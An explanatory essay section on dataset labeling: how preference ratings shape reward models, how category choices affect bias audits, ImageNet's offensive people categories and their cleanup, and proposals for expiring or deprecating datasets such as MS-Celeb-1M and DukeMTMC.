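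### Preference ratings

The same questions apply to a kind of label that developers use to train chat models. An annotator reads two answers to a request and chooses the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In a standard version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer X to answer Y is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*X − *r*Y))

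where *r*X and *r*Y are the two scores. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. The scores that fit best differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favor of the blunt answer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with higher scores, which pushes it toward bluntness with everyone, including people like the 40.

Unlike a majority vote, the scores preserve how close the result was, but not who was on which side. If 40 annotators favoured bluntness and 60 opposed it, the difference would be about −0.4 and the push would reverse. The result could also change if the developer's guidelines told annotators to value tact regardless of their own preferences. Some of the 100 will have skimmed both answers and picked one.

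## Categories, and whether datasets should expire

Categories limit what annotators can answer and affect what people find when they later check a model for bias. Dylan Baker's explainer for Google PAIR demonstrates this with a program that classifies shapes as shaded or unshaded. To find out whether the program does worse on circles, triangles or rectangles, the developer needs annotators to sort the shapes, but some are lumpy and fit none of the three categories.

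To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a program classifies 20 shapes: four circles, four triangles, four rectangles, four irregular shapes with rounded edges and four irregular shapes with points. It gets six wrong, including two triangles, one rectangle and three of the rounded irregular shapes. The developer can tell annotators to give irregular shapes the nearest name, "circle" for rounded ones and "triangle" for pointed ones, or to label them all "other".

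| Errors, by instruction | Circles | Triangles | Rectangles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest name | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | none filed |
| "Other" | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Under the first instruction, the program does worst on circles. Under the second, it does best on circles and worst on triangles, although it has made the same six mistakes. Triangles can also come out worst under the first instruction, with 2 of 4 wrong, if the annotators think the pointed shapes look more like rectangles.

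Keeping all five groups separate would show that the rounded irregular shapes cause most of the errors. But someone has to think of that distinction first, and in a group of four shapes, a single mistake changes that group's error rate by 25 percentage points. Baker also argues that adding detail never removes the need to choose what to include, because any description leaves something out.

### ImageNet's categories for people

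The choice of categories matters more when they describe people, as some of ImageNet's did. Its makers wanted pictures for English nouns, so they took their categories from WordNet, the dictionary database that Zad and colleagues later used to correct the emotion lexicon. WordNet dates from the 1980s and arranges words in a hierarchy, where a greyhound is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each noun, and workers on Mechanical Turk selected the ones that fit. By 2011 ImageNet had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for kinds of people.

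A dictionary needs insults because people use them and readers look them up, but a list of things to recognize in photographs does not. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) describes a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser" and a woman asleep in an airplane seat labeled "snob". It compares such labeling to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and argues that deleting the offensive terms would not solve the problem, since nobody can build training data from a neutral position.

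The maintainers did delete them. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how twelve graduate students read the category names and flagged any that were offensive, or that could offend when misapplied, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated each remaining category from 1 to 5 for how easily they could picture it. "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20 and "skier" 4.50. The researchers recommended against training models on categories rated below 4.

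| ImageNet's people | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

Categories that are hard to picture tend to contain stereotyped images. A photograph may not show whether someone is Bahamian, but a search engine will return pictures of people in traditional Bahamian costume, and annotators will accept those pictures. A model can then learn the stereotype well. The category "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 and contained many pictures of old artifacts. A test model still recognized it 89 percent of the time because the pictures looked alike.

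The ratings had faults too. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, though nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues suspected that some workers had pictured their own daughters.

In 2021, the maintainers released a version with only the 158 remaining categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that these still included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. Every image under "rapper" was of a Black man, and almost all the images under "model" were sexualized pictures of women. Luccioni and Crawford write that the students had assessed images, but the maintainers say the students assessed only category names, which would explain how a harmless word like "model" passed. The new version also kept 25,593 images from deleted categories because they had a second label. Some of these second labels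 were harmless, such as "singer" for an image previously labeled "songstress", but an image previously labeled "cover girl" was now labeled "G-string".

### Whether the categories can be repaired

Crawford told Undark, for *Limits to Growth*, that the technology industry's usual response to deep criticism is "just to delete a few of these problematic labels". ImageNet's maintainers removed 94 percent of its categories for people, so "a few" is unfair in that case, but Crawford's objection also applies to the 6 percent they kept.

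Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, found five arguments in Crawford's 2021 book *Atlas of AI* and concluded that Crawford never quite settles whether the problem can be solved. Three of the arguments allow for a solution. The most optimistic is that better experts, more money and regular revisions would produce fair categories. A second is that the prejudice lies in language and institutions, so the categories will improve only as society does. A third is that developers can catalog objects but should not catalog people the same way, and should either leave them out or include them more respectfully, perhaps with their consent.

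The other two arguments rule out a full repair. One is that whoever draws up categories exercises power over the people in them, however many categories there are. The other is that turning things into data removes their context and forces unlike things into the same category, and adding more data would only repeat this. Brown thinks Crawford prefers the argument from power. Luccioni and Crawford make that argument directly, calling the labeling of identity from an image "an act of exerting power over a human subject". The MetaFilter reader who agreed that "classification is violence" put it more strongly.

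The people whose photographs were labeled "loser" had no say in it, but some classification protects the people classified. An auditor who wants to know whether face recognition works worse on dark skin has to sort the faces by skin color. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin color and age of people in ImageNet to measure which groups were missing. The finding that Black annotators were more likely to call a tweet sexist also depended on a record of their race. If all classification is violence, then these uses are violence too, and the word no longer distinguishes them from labeling someone a "loser". The argument about lost context is also too broad, because every description loses some context.

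A narrower and more convincing objection is that strangers should not assign identities to people from a photograph. The photograph often lacks the necessary information, and the person can't correct the result. For a dataset called Casual Conversations, Facebook instead paid about 3,100 people to take part and had them supply their own age and gender. They can withdraw at any time. The company kept some power over the participants because it chose the questions, but they could refuse. Ordinary revision seems good enough for ImageNet's object categories, such as mushrooms and coffee tables.

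### How data goes out of date

Brown mentions annual revisions as a way to keep categories current. Davis's proposal is stricter because an expired dataset would go out of use. Davis justifies expiry on the grounds that values change, but the example TechCentral.ie reports, ImageNet's use of flip phones to represent "cell phone", shows a change in phones that didn't require any change in values.

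Some problems come from neither kind of change. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) point out that ImageNet's worst labels would probably have offended people in 2009 too. They suggest that the decade or so before the labels drew criticism had more to do with growing public concern and academic venues becoming more willing to publish such work. A five-year expiration date might have forced a review sooner, though a reviewer in 2014 might not have looked at the labels for people.

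A dataset can also become a problem because people use it differently. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a 2007 collection for testing whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. The best reported accuracy was 84.5 percent in 2010 and had reached 99.9 percent by the time of the study. As programs improved, companies began to advertise their scores. Only 3 of the 38 results posted before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. The collection's makers had originally praised its diversity, because earlier collections mostly came from laboratories. In 2019 they added a warning that the same photographs were not diverse enough to judge commercial products.

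Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, argue that a model trained on old data can fail at current tasks, and note that WordNet has "washwoman" but not "smartphone". They do not measure the effect. An invented case shows how large it could be. Suppose a model recognizes 95 percent of flip phones and 40 percent of smartphones. If 80 percent of the phones it meets are flip phones, it recognizes

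0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent

of them. Years later, when only 2 percent are flip phones, the same model recognizes about 41 percent. A developer who still uses the original test images will keep getting 84 percent and notice nothing. So old test data can be as harmful as old training data. The same model may recognize zebras as well as ever, which makes a single date for a whole dataset rather crude.

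A dataset's age is difficult to separate from other causes of lower accuracy. Luccioni and Crawford describe a 2019 project in which Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet by the original method. They took pictures from the same period as the originals to rule out age as a cause, and models still did worse on the new ones. Lower accuracy on new images is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has aged. A better test would be to train the same model on equally large collections from different years and compare the results on recent images.

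### Use after withdrawal

An expiration date helps only if people respect it, and researchers have kept using datasets after they were withdrawn. In the spring of 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of campus surveillance video. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. Among those published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the other papers were similar, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

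Most of this use was through derivatives. One team had automatically cropped the Duke video into a smaller dataset for recognizing the same person on different cameras, which became more popular than the original. Twenty online repositories still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Someone who downloads such a model gets none of the photographs and may never learn what data it was trained on.

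Poor explanations probably made matters worse. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and the Duke apology appeared in a student newspaper. Of the six fully or partly withdrawn datasets that Luccioni and colleagues examined, only Tiny Images came with a public request to stop using it and delete any copies. Even this clear notice did not stop Tiny Images from circulating, and its widely used offshoots CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained active.

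Replacing a dataset with a better version has not worked well either. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 ImageNet models in a popular software library. Twenty were newer than the cleaned 2021 release, but only one used it.

Regulators can force a company to delete data, which a dataset's makers cannot do by printing an expiry date in its documentation. In a settlement with Ever, a company that had trained face recognition on its customers' photographs, the US Federal Trade Commission required it to delete the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models it had built with users' pictures.

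### Objections to expiry

The most obvious objection to discarding datasets is the cost of replacing them. ImageNet's team first considered hiring undergraduates at ten dollars an hour, but Brown recounts that the work would have taken nearly a century. Mechanical Turk made the project feasible, with workers sorting about 50 images a minute. A team that had to replace its dataset every few years would be tempted to work that fast again and might well repeat the old mistakes. Large companies could also afford replacements more easily than universities.

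Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work already gets little recognition and that a duty to maintain old data would make it less attractive. The curators interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that they lost images when links broke and had to look for substitutes that matched the original mix. They also had no good way to find out who was using their data, so they would struggle to tell users that it had expired.

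Expiry would also make progress harder to measure. If one model scores 84 percent on an old test and another scores 88 percent on its replacement, nobody can tell from those scores which is better. Researchers could run both models on both tests for a year or two, as long as the older model is still available. But keeping an old test does not guarantee a fair comparison. Up to 10 percent of the test images in the CIFAR datasets have duplicates in the training images, so a model can get those right by memorizing the training images. Other researchers made a corrected version, but many people kept using the original. ImageNet scores are already hard to compare because several versions are in use. Clearly numbered editions with end dates might make scores easier to compare.

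Historians have a different objection. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025) warn that removing bias from data also removes the chance to study it as a historical phenomenon. One entry in the Scottish archive catalog they used describes Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor born in 1898, as a young married woman with two small children who "found it difficult to keep her medical career going". Some readers will see a sexist assumption and others an accurate account of her circumstances. The researchers trained models to flag such language for archivists and left the text in place.

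Crawford and Paglen point out that when a dataset disappears, systems trained on it may still be in use, and investigators who can't see the data lose a way to work out why those systems behave as they do.

These objections apply to deletion much more than to expiry. A maintainer can forbid new training on a dataset and still let historians and investigators read it. Luccioni and colleagues propose such controlled access for research, legal evidence and historical records. Controlled access does not fully address the objections of people in MS-Celeb-1M who never agreed to be included, and some of them would reasonably prefer deletion. There is little reason to delete published text such as the Brown Corpus.

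### Current procedures

Deprecation is the formal term for a maintainer's withdrawal of a dataset. Luccioni and colleagues proposed publishing a report with each deprecation that gives the reasons, a timeline, a way to appeal, rules for later access and a list of affected derivatives. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that they had not used deprecated data. Permanent identifiers would help people trace copies, but Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 datasets they checked in 2021 had one.

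Some data catalogs now offer a simple form of expiry. LNDS's *Deprecate datasets*, a guide to one such catalog, describes how a manager can mark a dataset as unsuitable for new analyses while users keep access to it for reference. The guide's example is a table of 2020 employment statistics after newer figures have come out. This is close to what Davis asked for, except that someone has to decide when to mark the dataset.

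*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a procedure for deprecating benchmarks, the datasets and tasks that researchers use to compare models. The maintainers assess the benchmark, publish a report and notify users. They can correct faulty parts, such as wrong labels or outdated tasks, or withdraw the whole benchmark. If the maintainers have abandoned it, a government agency, industry group or public-interest group can deprecate it and add it to a public list. Because these groups have their own motives, they should be especially transparent under the proposal. An expiration date set at release would be especially useful for abandoned datasets, because it would warn users even with nobody left to issue a notice.
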